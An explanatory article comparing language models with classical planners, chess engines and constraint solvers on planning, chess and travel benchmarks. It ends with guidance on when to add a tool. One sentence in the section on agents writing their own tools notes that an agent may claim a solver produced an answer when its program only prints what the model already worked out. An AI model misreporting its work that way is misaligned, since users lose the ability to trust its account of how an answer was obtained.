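*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a test of language models on 360 new planning problems, without tools. A sound validator checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, added in a later revision of the paper, solved 245. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

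| Domain (45 problems each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening nuts with a limited supply of spanners | 45 | 30 |
| Making and serving sandwiches | 44 | 23 |
| Stacking blocks | 34 | 29 |
| Painting floor tiles | 25 | 21 |
| Delivering packages by truck | 30 | 33 |
| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 15 | 22 |
| Running a lift | 36 | 45 |
| Directing planetary rovers | 16 | 31 |

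These results contradict the 2024 claim that language models can't plan. Replacing every name with random letters lowered Gemini's total only to 231 solved problems. Gemini often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so it may have benefited from similar problems in its training data. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than it had with the original names.

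The model and the planner do well in different domains. Using the better one in each domain would have solved 279 problems. Since the validator rejects invalid plans from either one, the only downside of running both is the extra time and money.

However, the planner typically takes seconds on one processor core, while the models need large clusters of graphics chips and far more energy. Classical planners are also much better at finding the shortest plan, which this test did not require. The problems were already written in PDDL, so the test left out the work of translating a request into that language.

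### Chess without an engine

In Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ChessArena*, none of 13 models beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to random moves. The paper appeared in July 2026, but newer models play much better. The following ratings come from Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, who ran 39 models on Kaggle's Game Arena, a public platform where models play each other:

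| Model | Chess rating, November 2026 | Tokens per turn | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 16,255 | 16.0 cents |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1459 | 11,455 | 4.2 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 6,684 | 30.7 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 2,231 | 7.3 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1315 | 9,176 | 10.7 cents |
| o3 | 931 | 19,572 | 15.4 cents |

The table's scale sets the weakest model to zero, so its ratings are not equivalent to human ratings. A separate test rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 on the scale used by the chess website Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2730. Gemini 4 Carbon is 333 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro in the table, which would put it at very roughly 2500 on Lichess.

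*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier round in which models had no tools and no list of legal moves. A model that submitted an illegal or unreadable move had three more tries before it lost the game. The best models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while the weakest often needed more than ten, mostly late in the game. Even 0.2 retries per game is about one every five games, and a rules engine can catch illegal moves with almost no computation.

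A model's strength in one game is also a poor predictor of its strength in another. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest rating across all ten games on the platform but came last of the 39 models in Dots and Boxes, a children's pencil-and-paper game.

### A chess network inside a language model

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) build the tool into the model in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. Their system, Queen, joins a small general-purpose language model to a neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Extra layers let the language model use the network's internal representation of the board while it writes a move and an explanation.

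The researchers first trained those layers on questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check, with answers that a program had generated and verified. After some training on example explanations, they repeated the following procedure seven times:

1. Queen names three promising moves in a position and explains the position that follows each one.
2. A second language model combines the three explanations into one for the original position.
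3. Stockfish compares the new line of play with Queen's original one, and the program discards the new explanation if its move is illegal or worse.
4. Queen trains on the explanations that remain.

Queen's rating on the Lichess scale rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. Each rating is approximate because it comes from only 32 games.

When the researchers removed the chess network at the early stage, the model's rating fell from 1782 to 514, a loss of 1,268 points. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports a loss of 2,183 points, but it subtracts 514 from 2697 instead of from the early-stage rating. A version that kept the network but wasn't trained to read it also rated 514, so the network helped only once the language model had learned to use it.

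The chess network alone had a rating of 2987, so it is enough for anyone who only wants a strong move. Queen adds an explanation, which is less reliable than the move. Queen scored 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge.

Training on Stockfish's verdicts improved Queen, and the model keeps that improvement even though it plays without running Stockfish. DeepSeek-R1 likewise improved by training on automatically checked answers. But training doesn't give the user a way to check a particular answer. On 1,000 chess puzzles, about one in twelve of Queen's first moves was a mistake, and identifying the mistakes still required an engine.

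### Trips without a solver

Models do much worse on tightly scheduled trips. *WorldTravel* (February 2026) contains 150 trips in five European cities, each combining constraints such as timed tickets, opening hours, minimum visit lengths and travel times. The best of ten models, GPT-5.2, produced a feasible schedule for 32.67% of the trips when given the information as text, and for 19.33% when given images of booking pages. Human participants scored 77.86% on a sample of 30 trips.

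A further test used 30 of the trips with the most fixed-time bookings. The researchers gave the models every time slot, opening time and travel time in a structured form, so the models didn't have to search. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 36.67%, the same as before. Its main difficulty was fitting the bookings together, which is what a constraint solver does.

The models' average success rate fell from 36.3% for trips with six or seven hard constraints to 3.4% for those with ten or eleven, though a dozen such constraints are a small problem for a solver.

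*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark with 533 possible trips and 267 impossible ones. The 15 models tested could search for flights, hotels, attractions and cars and calculate travel times, but had no solver. GPT-5.6 met every requirement on 46.2% of the possible trips, while the median model did so on 6.6%.

Most of GPT-5.6's failures involved needs that the traveller had not stated. When a request mentions elderly travellers or children, for example, the scoring program checks whether the bookings have suitable facilities. GPT-5.6 failed this check on 53.7% of the trips where it applied, but failed no other requirement on more than 13.3%. A solver wouldn't add those needs by itself, but it can enforce them like any other constraint once someone has listed what each kind of traveller requires.

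GPT-5.6 refused 97.0% of the impossible trips for the right reason, whereas o1-preview had missed most impossible block problems in 2024. But each impossible trip had one fairly simple cause: a named hotel, attraction or type of car that didn't exist, a missing flight, or a budget below the cheapest possible cost. Conflicts are harder to notice when they arise only from a combination of several reasonable requirements. The traveller also has to trust the model's refusal, whereas a solver can supply an unsatisfiable core.

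GPT-5.6 was the strongest model tested, and those released since July probably do better.

### The same model with and without a tool

The best way to measure what a tool adds is to give one model the same tasks with and without it. Few published comparisons do this with current models.

*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) compared several methods on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, giving each the same limit on solver calls. Longer reasoning and searching over the model's own thoughts both gave weak results, especially on block problems with disguised names. The best existing method had the model write the problem in PDDL and revise it for up to five rounds using the solver's error messages. Much larger models now plan well without this help, so the result may not apply to them.

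A small program that covers only some of the rules can also help. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to plan the days of a trip in parallel, while a fixed program rejects any booking that would exceed the budget, repeat a venue or mix incompatible transport. The system passed 52.65% of TravelPlanner's test requests, 8.67 percentage points more than a version that used the same model, training and tools but planned the days in order. The SMT system from 2024 scored 93.9%.

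Tools usually make answers slower. *SokoBench* (2026) tested reasoning models on Sokoban puzzles, first alone and then with a classical planner, and found that they were considerably slower with the planner. Planners often finish in seconds, so much of the delay probably came from the models writing the problem file, reading error messages and trying again.

*When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* (2026) reports that looking up facts in a database raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about events from 47.5% to 67.5%, but increased the average time per question from about 8 seconds to 317. A traveller might accept a five-minute wait, but someone using a chat window probably wouldn't. For writing persuasive replies to forum posts, a single prompt worked best.

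More reasoning can sometimes replace tool calls. In the travel tasks of *DeepPlanning* (2026), turning on extended reasoning in Claude Opus 4.5 improved its score and cut its average number of tool calls from 79.5 to 72.9. But using more tokens doesn't guarantee a better result. In Qi and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 270,000 tokens per trip and met every requirement on 4.9% of the trips where that was possible, while GPT-5.6 used about 46,000 tokens per trip.

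### Agents that write their own tools

Setting up a tool no longer has to take a programmer days. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) studies complete chess engines written by coding agents. The researchers tested whether each engine generated the right moves, then rated it in games against a fixed set of opponents. It is unclear how often agents write or call a solver without being asked.

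An agent's statement that it used a solver doesn't show that the solver produced the answer, because the program may only print an answer the model already worked out. The user can check this by saving the program and rerunning it with one number changed.

### Choosing the tool

A sensible starting point is the model alone, plus any verifier that is cheap to run. Five questions help to decide whether to add more:

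1. **Can the request be formalised?** If only part of it can, a tool can handle that part, and a person can judge the rest. If none of it can, a tool has nothing to work with.
2. **What does an undetected error cost?** If mistakes are cheap or obvious at once, the model alone is usually enough.
3. **Must the answer convince a third party?** If so, it needs a certificate or a proof, however accurate the model usually is.
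4. **Must someone know when no answer exists?** Only a complete method, such as an exact solver, can establish this. Repeated failures by a model can't.
5. **How often will the task recur?** Frequent use can justify a high set-up cost.

For the last question, let S be the cost of setting up the tool, d the reduction in the rate of undetected errors, L the loss from each error and t the extra cost per request. The tool pays for itself over n requests if:

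n × (d × L − t) > S

Suppose a travel agency pays €5,000 for a solver-based system that reduces undetected errors from 10% of trips to 2% and costs an extra €0.70 per trip to run. If each error costs €200, the system saves a net €15.30 per trip on average and pays for itself after 327 trips. If each error costs only €5, the system never pays for itself, because it prevents an average of just €0.40 of losses per trip.

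#### A new board game

A games club wants a computer opponent for a board game that a member invented. The rulebook is complete, so a model can formalise the game as code. An undetected error might spoil a game but would do little other harm. Nobody needs proof that a move is the best one or that something is impossible.

The choice therefore depends on how often the club will play. For a single evening, a member can ask a strong model for each move and check that it is legal. Gemini 4 Carbon cost 16 cents per turn in chess. At that price, a game in which the model takes 40 turns would cost about $6.40, and a thousand games would cost $6,400. For regular play, the club should have the model write the rules as code once and use Monte Carlo tree search to choose the moves. The inventor should also supply test positions for rare rules, such as tiebreaks.

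#### A family trip

A family is planning four days in Rome and Florence with a grandmother who can't climb many stairs. They want to visit three museums with timed entry, and the museum and train tickets are non-refundable. The times, prices and access requirements can be formalised, but "not too rushed" can't, unless the family agrees on a definition, such as two hours of free time each afternoon.

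An undetected error could cost the family several hundred euros. They don't need to convince anyone else that the plan works, but if the museum times conflict, they need to know which booking to change. That makes a constraint solver worth using, although building a whole travel system for one trip isn't worthwhile. They can ask an agent to write a short program that calls an SMT solver, then read the constraints in plain words. Before paying, they should check every time and price on the booking pages. For a weekend with refundable bookings and no timed tickets, the model's own itinerary would be enough.

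#### Splitting a payment

A company wants a function that splits a payment among several people in whole cents. The specification requires that the shares add up to the original amount and that no two differ by more than one cent. The precondition is that the amount is not negative and there is at least one person. A split always exists under these conditions, so the company doesn't need a solver to look for impossible cases.

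The payment function may run millions of times, and small errors could go unnoticed for months. An auditor may also want evidence that no money disappears. The company should have a model write the code and proof in a language such as Dafny, run the verifier, and give the auditor the specification to read. The proof only has to be written once, and it covers every later payment as long as the surrounding software calls the function correctly.

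When three people split €10.00, one must pay €3.34 and the others €3.33. The specification's two rules don't determine who pays the extra cent, so the company still has to decide.
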